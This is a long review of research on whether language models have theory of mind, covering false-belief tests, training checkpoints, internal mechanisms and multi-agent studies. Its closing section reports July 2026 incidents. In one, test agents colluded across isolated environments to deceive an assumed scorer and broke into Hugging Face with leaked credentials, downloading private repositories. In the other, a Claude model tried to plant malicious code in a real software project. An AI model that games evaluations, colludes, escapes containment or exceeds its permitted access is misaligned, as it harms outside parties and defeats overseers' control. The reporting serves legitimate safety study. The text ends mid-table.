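1. The model gives the answers that people give.
2. It reaches them by the same computation, whatever that is.
3. That computation uses a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and runs it backwards from an action to the beliefs behind it.

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether models give the same answers as people with whether they reach those answers in the same way. Kosinski, Strachan and Street compared models' answers with people's, while Ullman and Shapira used altered stories to argue that models reach their answers differently. Both groups could be right, because a model could give the same answers as people but reach them differently.

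This explains a good deal, but the distinction is less sharp in practice. An altered story also produces only an answer, so researchers can detect a different computation only when it leads to a different answer from the one people give, and people failed half of Strachan and colleagues' alterations. Hu and colleagues warn that altered stories can test general reasoning, for example about materials, instead of theory of mind. Researchers can study the computation more directly by looking inside the model.

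A false-belief test can differ in difficulty for people and models even when they score the same. Strachan and colleagues point out that people find false-belief stories hard because they have to set aside their own knowledge of where the object really is. A model with no perspective of its own may not have this problem, so passing could be easier for it than for a four-year-old.

### Whether the models had already seen the tests

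The classic false-belief stories have been in psychology papers and textbooks since the 1980s, so any large model has probably been trained on them. Kosinski therefore had new ones written in August 2021 and tested models whose training data, as far as he knew, ended before September 2021. Street and colleagues also wrote new stories. Strachan and colleagues tested models on both published items and new ones with the same logic, and GPT-4 did no worse on the new ones. GPT-3.5 did worse on new faux pas stories, but it had scored so badly on the published ones that memorization probably doesn't explain the difference. These precautions make it unlikely that the models simply reproduced answers from their training data.

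They don't rule out practice on the same kind of problem, which can raise scores a lot even without a leak, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for other tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included test data from BIG-Bench, the source of one of the six sets Shapira and colleagues used. Later training may also have included conversations with users. Shapira and colleagues conclude that nobody can confirm or refute a claim of spontaneous emergence without access to the training data. This is a serious problem for the field, since closed GPT models dominate the 58 papers in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

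Kosinski accepts part of this. He thinks a model would acquire theory of mind through exposure to stories about mistaken people, as children seem to, but that a memorised answer would not help it pass the controls. His argument counts against memorisation, but it does not rule out deliberate training on false-belief tasks with controls. In a letter to PNAS, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect such training because newer models improved so suddenly. They propose checking for it with transparent containers, where the character can see the contents and so has no false belief, because a model trained on the standard tasks should attribute one anyway. GPT-4 had already failed that check in Shapira and colleagues' study. But a model could pick up the same bias from ordinary text, and the sixteen-answer rule may partly explain the sudden improvement.

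Ullman also foresaw that developers can train on altered stories once researchers publish them, and he apologised in a footnote for probably having made this problem worse. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for when a closed model gets better at each new set of items while its underlying computation stays the same. The transparent-bag story has been online since February 2023, along with much discussion of the right answer. A model from 2026 that answers "popcorn" may therefore have learned either how people form beliefs from what they see or just the answer to this story.

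All the scores in these studies come from models released by the end of 2023. Street and colleagues published in 2026, but they finished collecting GPT-4's answers in January 2024, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still illustrates the dispute with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results don't show how models from 2025 and 2026 do on altered stories. The old failures are a poor guide, because many newer models reason at length before they answer, which Shapira and colleagues' test did not allow. A fair test of current models would need unpublished alterations and people's answers to the same stories. To find out whether the ability arose as a by-product, researchers would also need a model with public training data and saved checkpoints, so they could check what it had been trained on by the time it began to pass.

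## When false-belief performance appears in training, traced through saved checkpoints

Kosinski's claim about GPT models was hard to check because OpenAI released neither their training data nor their checkpoints. Both are available for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested OLMo 2 checkpoints to find out when the models begin to pass false-belief tests and what else they can do by then. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) had traced the same models three months earlier. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 finished models with public weights. All three papers use the same 192 short passages, which some of the same researchers had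 written for a 2023 study of GPT-3.

### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

In one of the stories, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In the true-belief version, David watches her move it before he goes out. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model has to complete the sentence.

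There are twelve such stories, each with both kinds of belief and both endings. The versions also vary which location is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, so a model can't do well just by naming the first or last one. This gives 12 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 passages.

Rivière and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two locations:

score = log₂(p(old location) / p(new location)).

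If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.6 and "fridge" 0.15, the ratio is 4 and the score is 2. A positive score is correct if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it. Accuracy depends only on the sign, so a score of 0.1 counts as much as a score of 2.

The true-belief passages serve the same purpose as Kosinski's controls. A model that always prefers one location, whether old or new, is only 50% accurate overall.

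### Size and training volume

Rivière and colleagues tested OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens. They also tested the older, open Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on only 299 billion tokens. Neither size nor a large volume of text was enough alone. The Pythia models stayed around chance regardless of size, and the smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, although it had seen 13 times as much text as any of them. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, late in pretraining.

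The two families also differ in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training text. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7B OLMo 2 model needed at least 300 billion tokens before its accuracy on these passages stayed above chance. The Pythia models' training ended at almost exactly that point, so the larger ones may not have trained for long enough.

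Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the 7B model's grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The model chose correctly more than 80% of the time within 25 billion tokens of training, a twelfth of what it needed for the false-belief test, and its accuracy then held steady. Its accuracy on false beliefs fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint and later got worse, so any date for the start of that ability is approximate.

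These checkpoints are good evidence that the ability began as a by-product of predicting text. The 7B and 13B models improved on false-belief tests during the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining or any fine-tuning. According to the models' technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), that first stage uses mostly web text, and midtraining adds the selected and synthetic data.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also looked for the test passages in the training data and found no copies in the fine-tuning data. In the web data, they checked only pages known to host the passages, and the crawled versions did not contain them. The passages are therefore unlikely to have been in the training data, but the web is full of stories with the same plot, and the models were surely trained on many of them. The researchers suggest pretraining a model on text without such stories to measure how much false-belief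 performance depends on them.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

Averaged over all the checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues tested, the 7B and 13B models passed more than half of the false-belief passages only if the ending named the belief. With "thinks", they got 62% and 68% right, and without it 28% and 30%. By the end of pretraining, the 13B model was slightly above chance without the word as well. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give scores for the last checkpoint of the first stage, and include a 32B model:

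| Correct answers | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, with "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| False belief, without "thinks" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, with "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| True belief, without "thinks" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

With "thinks" in the ending, the 13B model correctly named the old location for 94% of the false beliefs. But it also named the old location for 81% of the true ones, where David had watched the move, so it got only 19% of those right. What David had seen made a difference of only 13 points. Without "thinks", the model named the old location for 54% of the false beliefs and 10% of the true ones, a difference of 44 points. Its answers therefore depended more on what David had seen when the ending left out "thinks", even though 54% on false beliefs seems barely better than guessing. The 32B model shows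 the same pattern, with differences of 33 points with "thinks" and 58 points without it.

Rivière and colleagues saw part of this happen late in the 13B model's pretraining, when its accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" suddenly dropped and its accuracy on false beliefs without "thinks" suddenly rose. Both changes mean the model named the old location more often. A simple bias towards old locations could produce them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model still got 90% of the true beliefs right when the ending didn't contain "thinks".

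The word "thinks" may itself suggest a mistake. Someone who knows that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David *knows* it is there, so "David thinks it's in the fridge" suggests that it might not be. A model trained on ordinary text could easily learn this association. Trott and colleagues found that the 613 people who had each read one passage for the 2023 study also named the old location more often after "thinks". The size of this effect was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models, but what the character had seen affected people's answers far more than it affected any model's.

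Kouwenhoven and colleagues also produced the bias artificially in a fine-tuned version of the 7B model. Using eleven of the stories, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between endings with and without "thinks", then added or subtracted that average while the model read the twelfth. Accuracy rose both when they added it to false-belief passages without "thinks" and when they subtracted it from true-belief passages with "thinks". This is fairly direct evidence that the word causes the pattern.

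The bias seems to grow with scale. Across 17 models from six families, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, so a test that used only false beliefs would have missed the decline.

### What fine-tuning changed

Rivière and colleagues followed the OLMo 2 models through midtraining, SFT and preference training, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The 13B model improved most on false-belief passages whose endings lacked the word "thinks", which the researchers consider the best test of reasoning about beliefs. Its performance hardly changed on passages whose endings included "thinks", so it still failed the true-belief ones.

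Most of the 13B model's gain on false beliefs without "thinks" was probably a real improvement in distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. A stronger bias towards the old location would also have raised that score, but it would have lowered the true-belief scores, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that these later stages had little effect on those. The evidence for a real improvement is weaker for the 32B model because its true-belief scores fell markedly.

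In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' larger sample, training models to reason at length improved accuracy overall but lowered it on false-belief items that didn't contain the word "thinks". However, the researchers measured only the probability of the next word, so these models had no chance to reason before they answered.

### Where the wine was and who had moved it

To answer correctly about David's belief, a reader seems to need to know some simpler facts, such as where the wine was and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues added endings to test for these facts and ran them on checkpoints of the 13B model from throughout pretraining.

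| What the ending asked for | 13B model |
|---|---|
| Where the object was at the start and at the end | Learned before the belief test, and more accurate |
| Who moved the object to its new place | Learned before the belief test, and more accurate |
| Who put the object in its first place | Usually wrong, naming the person who moved it later |
| Where the person who moved it thinks it is | Usually wrong, naming the old location |

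The first two rows are what we would expect if the model first learned to follow a story and then used that skill to work out beliefs, but the order alone is weak evidence for this. Questions about locations may just be easier, and grammar came even earlier.

The other two rows are harder to explain. The 13B model tended to answer that Marta had put the wine in the garage, although David had. The error remained when Rivière and colleagues used the same verb for both people, so the wording didn't cause it. But David would look in the garage because he left the wine there. If the model worked out his belief from the events, it should have been able to report who did what. A model can use information internally without being able to report it, so these answers aren't conclusive, but they make it less likely that the model had a single, coherent picture of the story.

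The question about Marta's own belief should be the easiest, because she moved the wine herself and is never mistaken. Ullman had found that davinci-003 failed a similar question. The 13B model preferred the garage, the old location, when the passage ended "Marta thinks the wine is in the". In Rivière and colleagues' statistical analysis, using "thinks" multiplied the odds of the old location over the new one by about nine. Those odds were also about two and a half times as high when David was mistaken, even though the question wasn't about him. Of the other models, only the 14-million-parameter Pythia made the same error. Most of the others probably answered correctly because they tend to name the new location anyway.

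Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model has several overlapping sensitivities instead of one ability to reason about minds, which fits the results well. The model responds to whether someone in the story missed the move and to whether the ending contains a word like "thinks", but it doesn't reliably connect either cue to the right person. When the question is about David's false belief, both cues make the correct answer more likely.

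Children go through a similar reversal. Before age four, they usually pass true-belief tasks and fail false-belief ones. From about four until eight or ten, many do the opposite, and they pass both only later. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested two explanations on 165 children aged four to seven. One is that children follow a simple rule that anyone who can't see an object doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. The other is that they understand beliefs but are confused by a question with such an obvious answer, so they look for a catch.

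To make the question less odd, Schidelko and Rakoczy added a second character who really was mistaken. Children then mostly answered correctly about both characters, which the simple rule can't explain. A critic replied that only the older children had done well. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (October 2026), Rakoczy and Schidelko responded that every age group scored at least 75% when they counted only children who had passed a separate false-belief test.

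Children who seem to understand belief show the same reversal, so the reversal in the 13B model doesn't by itself prove that the model lacks that understanding. But the explanation that works for children fits the model poorly. When David is mistaken, asking about Marta makes sense in the same way that helped the children, yet the model was more likely to get Marta wrong in those passages.

### Forty-one finished models

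Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from five families, most with fewer than 35 billion parameters. After correction for multiple tests, only 14 models' answers depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object being moved. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, versions of the 13B OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

Each tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 8 points. Neither the number of training tokens nor instruction tuning had a significant effect once size was taken into account. This is compatible with Rivière and colleagues' finding that more text helped only models that were large enough. Larger models didn't always score higher, though, as the 13B OLMo 2 beat the 32B version. In a separate check on seven larger models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored highest, at 73.4%.

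Small choices in method affect scores about as much as model size does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' four scores for the 13B model average 64%, about ten points below Trott and colleagues' score for the finished base model. The two papers calculate the probability of a word differently, which may account for much of the gap. Midtraining also took place between the two measurements, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change during it. The form of the question mattered less. When Trott and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models a direct question instead of having them complete a sentence, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve.

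Whether the character had seen the move also helped predict people's answers beyond what any model's scores could. People draw on something that these models did not get from text, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues mention social interaction, experience of the physical world and innate abilities as possible sources, but their data can't distinguish between them.

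### Other stories, and models that reason first

All of these results come from twelve stories that share one plot, and other stories can give different results. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used passages in which two people paint a cup in different colours and a third, Carol, sees only one of them do it. The model had to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed. One of them got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether Carol had seen the first or the second painter.

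Three 7-billion-parameter models passed in both cases. When Carol has seen the second painter, her belief is true, so the word "thinks" evidently doesn't always lead models of this size to treat a belief as false. These passages are much shorter than the wine story and say explicitly whom Carol saw, which may be why smaller models can pass them.

People still do better than models on other stories. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models the false-belief stories that Strachan and colleagues had used. The models got 77% right on average, and people got 98%.

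The models are also modest by the standards of late 2026. The largest one researchers followed through its checkpoints has 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the results come from models that had to answer without reasoning first. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several commercial models that reason first, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Claude averaged 0.71 out of 1 when it could reason first and 0.50 when it could not, although it had a perfect score on the standard false-belief stories either way.

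This comparison is rough because it uses only 14 altered questions, and some errors remained even with reasoning. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. Adu should be able to see where the flower is after returning to the room. All the models got this wrong. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task" and then concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

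## How models pass false-belief tests, and whether they act on what they infer

Causal intervention gives more direct evidence of how a model reaches its answers than altering stories or comparing checkpoints does. Researchers run a model on two versions of a story, copy an internal signal from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on whatever that signal carries. If it changes to the answer they predicted, they also learn something about what the signal represents.

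### One story, layer by layer

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used this method on short stories about two people who each fill an opaque container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

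The main experiments used Llama-3-70B, which processes text in 80 layers. At each token, the model holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates, and attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the computation runs roughly as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the people and containers carry labels for their order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
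2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" holds copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, along with a label of its own, "second drink".
3. The labels for Carla and the cup also travel from the question to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them to the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieve the label "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use that label to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

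Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket. This suits a model that reads the story before the question, because it can label everything first and later fetch only what it needs.

The best evidence for the labels comes from a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the signal at the last token from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the signal contained the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers, the signal evidently meant "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

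If the prompt adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model should also answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found a third lookback for this. They could change the answer from "unknown" by replacing signals at the sentence about who can see whom, up to layer 23, or at the question, after layer 31. Between those layers they had to replace both, as one would expect if the model matches information at one place with information at the other.

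The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, which is strong evidence that the models solve these stories systematically. But while a character may not know about another's drink, no character holds a false belief about it, and the prompt explains how people form beliefs. The researchers did also find the mechanism on BigToM, an existing set of stories in which a character may miss an important event.

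### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Labels that tie things together are useful for any text with several objects in it, so lookbacks need not be specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked how much of the computation is. They studied Qwen2.5-14B, and repeated some of the experiments on Gemma-2-27B, using three tasks with the same structure:

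| Task | Old value is right | New value is right | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives off | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
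| Python code | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of list `a`, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b` | `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so they do | What is `b[1]`, after a change to `a[1]`? |

Like Alice's belief, the photograph and the copied list can be out of date, but neither involves a mind. Two more stories, about dyed hair and a library book, came in belief and photograph versions.

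To find a signal that marks a belief as out of date, Sahin and colleagues paired prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. In one, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. Alice would go to Elm Avenue in both. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second. Some heads pushed the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's original location in the second prompt, although it is not the answer to either prompt. These heads seem to signal that the model should use the original location, whatever it is.

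Sahin and colleagues call this divergence detection, because the heads respond when a representation no longer matches the world. Most of the important heads are in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen's 48 layers. A largely separate group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. When two prompts differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads.

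Most of the heads that mattered for beliefs also mattered for photographs and code. Sahin and colleagues then tested whether the signals were interchangeable. For 22 of the divergence heads, they averaged the difference between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts in one task and added that average while the model did another task. The table gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own signal.

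| Source of the signal | Effect on beliefs | Effect on photographs | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal from photographs changed the model's predictions about Alice slightly more than a signal from other stories about beliefs. The weaker effects elsewhere in the table suggest that the signals are also partly specific to each task.

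The evidence is weaker that the divergence signal determines which location the later heads attend to. Changing the signal did move those heads' attention to the other location, but the model then named that location in only 31% of the prompts where Alice had seen the move and 5% of those where she had missed it.

### Whether a general mechanism counts against theory of mind

Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional circuits that deal only with beliefs. Their stories are also short and regular, and the question about each one concerns a single person's view of two possible places, so the stories can't show whether the divergence heads register *whose* view is out of date.

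That gap matters because the OLMo 2 model was more likely to misjudge Marta's belief about the wine when David had missed the move, and a divergence signal that isn't attached to a particular person could produce this error. Prakash and colleagues found labels that do attach drinks to people, including in Qwen2.5-14B, so that model has both the labels and the divergence signal. A story in which Alice and Bob hold different beliefs would test whether it combines them.

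Sahin and colleagues also leave open whether the heads form in pretraining or later. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that studies how models work internally, reports that "belief heads" form in the Pythia models during pretraining. Disabling these heads did more damage as the models got better at belief tasks. They may not be the same heads as Sahin and colleagues', though. The tasks must also differ from Rivière and colleagues' wine stories, because Pythia models stayed around chance on those.

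Psychologists have had a similar debate about children. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik found that preschoolers had trouble with out-of-date photographs as well as with false beliefs, so failing a false-belief test might reflect a general difficulty with outdated representations. But brain imaging suggests that adults' brains are partly specialised for reasoning about beliefs. The right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs, although Sahin and colleagues note that some researchers dispute how to interpret this.

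Relying on a general mechanism doesn't by itself count against a model having theory of mind. People also need memory and language to work out what someone believes, and we still call the result belief attribution. The finding doesn't affect the first of Hu and colleagues' three claims, that models give the same answers as people. It counts somewhat against the second, that models and people use the same computation, if people rely on dedicated machinery. The third claim requires a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and detecting that Alice's information is old is only one part of that.

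The finding is a bigger problem for the false-belief test. If much of what a model needs to pass the test also lets it keep track of a Python list, passing is weak evidence of any ability specific to understanding minds. Tests of whether a model can use someone's belief to predict what they will do, or to respond to them, are more demanding.

### Mary and the mouldy Pringles

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions, each with two options:

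- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the roughly one-third that all three human checkers approved. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model being tested has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can.

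| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould, but it did no better at predicting that she would pay than guessing, which would score 50%. It also usually rated her decision to pay as unreasonable.

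In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its written reasoning started from the fact that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, which the neighbour could not have known.

Reminding the models of their own answers to the awareness question helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. Asking the models to think step by step helped less, and all three models tested this way scored below 40% on judgement. At least for behaviour, then, the models could often use the belief when reminded of it, but did not use it unprompted.

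The design has a weakness that the false-belief tests had before researchers added controls. The character is unaware in every story, so the right answers are always that she doesn't know, acts normally and is reasonable to do so. A model inclined to answer "no" would do very well on awareness and badly on judgement. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 91.8% on awareness, 30 points above the 3-billion-parameter version, more likely because it tends to answer "no" than because it understands better. Such a bias may explain some of the gap, but it doesn't explain the errors on behaviour, where the options are two actions, or GPT-4o's reasoning about the snake.

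Newer models haven't steadily closed the gap. GPT-5 (August 2025) did much better than Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) on judgement but no better on behaviour. The reasoning model o1 scored 25 points lower on behaviour than its preview version, and more reasoning effort raised o1's score by only 1.4 points. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning tends to go with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, and that limiting its length improves scores. De Haan and colleagues, who had found reasoning models more robust to altered stories, attribute that robustness to finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. More reasoning of this kind won't help if it leaves out what the character knows.

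In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß found the gap again in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*). Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. A few steps of extra training on an answered question from a related story raised it only to 37.1%, but combining the training with the reminder raised it to 69.7%. Giving the model such answered questions as examples, without training, raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

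Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% on judgement for the same Llama model without help, so scores depend a good deal on the testing procedure. Neither paper covers the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-5's scores are a poor guide to theirs.

### Notes on poker opponents

A model that repeatedly meets the same opponents, customers or evaluators could learn what to expect of them. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas Hold'em poker in sessions of 100 hands. The agents could keep a file of notes between hands in half of the sessions and received advice on poker strategy in half, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

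Claude then graded the notes from 0 to 5. A note that calls an opponent aggressive is at level 2, and one that predicts what an opponent will do in a given situation is at level 3. At level 5, the agent considers what the opponent thinks of it, for example by noting that its bluffs will work because the opponent believes it plays cautiously.

| Notes | Strategy advice | Highest level, average | Opening moves that fit a cautious standard strategy | Hands with a bluff based on a view of the opponent |
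|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 67% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 68% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 79% | 0% |
| No | No | 0 | 78% | 0% |

(The averages are hard to square with Lin and Hou's remark that individual agents often reached level 5.)

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge. But they graded the agents' notes, so an agent without notes would score zero whatever it had inferred about its opponents. This may also explain the zeros for bluffs, since a bluff counted only if the agent's view of its opponent had motivated it. The modelling also wasn't wholly spontaneous, because agents without strategy advice were instructed to track opponents.

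The agents' play is better evidence. Agents with notes departed more often from the standard strategy, and their play against an opponent tended to shift after they first described that opponent, though the shift was not statistically significant. Lin and Hou checked 56 of the descriptions against the opponents' actual play, and 55.4% were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from the others, which is close to chance. More emphatic descriptions tended to go with more unusual opponents. All three players were the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

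*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) avoided that problem by seating seven different models at one table for 1,000 hands. Grok 4 scored highest at reading opponents, with 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate test compared three of the models with and without notes from an earlier session. With notes, GPT-5.4 finished each session with about 115 more chips on average, from a starting stack of 1,000, while Kimi K2 finished with about 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 with about 43 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant over ten pairs of sessions, so the test doesn't show that the models profited from keeping notes on their opponents.

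Models made more accurate predictions in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had them forecast each other's moves in simulated nuclear crises, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and some forecasts were badly wrong at the most important moments.

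### An instruction to consider the other agents

Cooperation also depends on anticipating others, especially when agents can't communicate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see each other's guesses or know the size of their group.

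In a later summary, Riedl (2026) gives an example in which ten agents' guesses must add up to 55. If all ten guess 5, the total is 50, so they all move up to 6 and reach 60, then go back down. They can succeed only if some guess differently from others, for instance if five guess 5 and five guess 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The weights were the same in all three, so any difference between conditions came from the prompts.

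To measure coordination, Riedl calculated how much the current guesses of three agents reveal about the whole group's next error:

I₃ = I(X_i, X_j, X_k ; V_next).

X_i, X_j and X_k are the three agents' guesses, each measured against an equal share of the target, and V_next is how far the group's total is from the target in the next round. I is mutual information, which is zero if the guesses don't help predict that error. After correction for chance and for trends over time, I₃ was around zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third, so groups told to consider the other agents behaved more predictably as a whole. Their members also settled into more distinct roles, such as consistently guessing high or low.

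Yet groups in the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they hit the target. The instruction may have helped indirectly, by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but Riedl found that this effect fell just short of significance. The prompt clearly changed how the groups behaved, but it is much less clear that it improved their performance. This fits the conclusion of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly.

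Llama-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave results similar to GPT-4.1's, while the much smaller Llama-8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Some agents running Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, got stuck in endless loops of reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with feedback that depended on the other agents' guesses.

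## Two incidents of July 2026 in which agents combined these capabilities

Riedl's agents coordinated only when a prompt told them to consider the rest of their group. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing began working together without such a prompt, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. Later that month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

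### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some of these were impossible, so an agent could have days of computing time and no legitimate way to finish. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

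Each agent ran in its own isolated environment, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some noticed traces of other agents there and started leaving messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

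Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended flaw. Most of what they did next was an attempt to fool that scorer, although OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check.

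The agents entered Hugging Face's systems to look for information about how the scorer worked. They used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, eventually gained administrator-level access to parts of the systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had a model classify the reasons they gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

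| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
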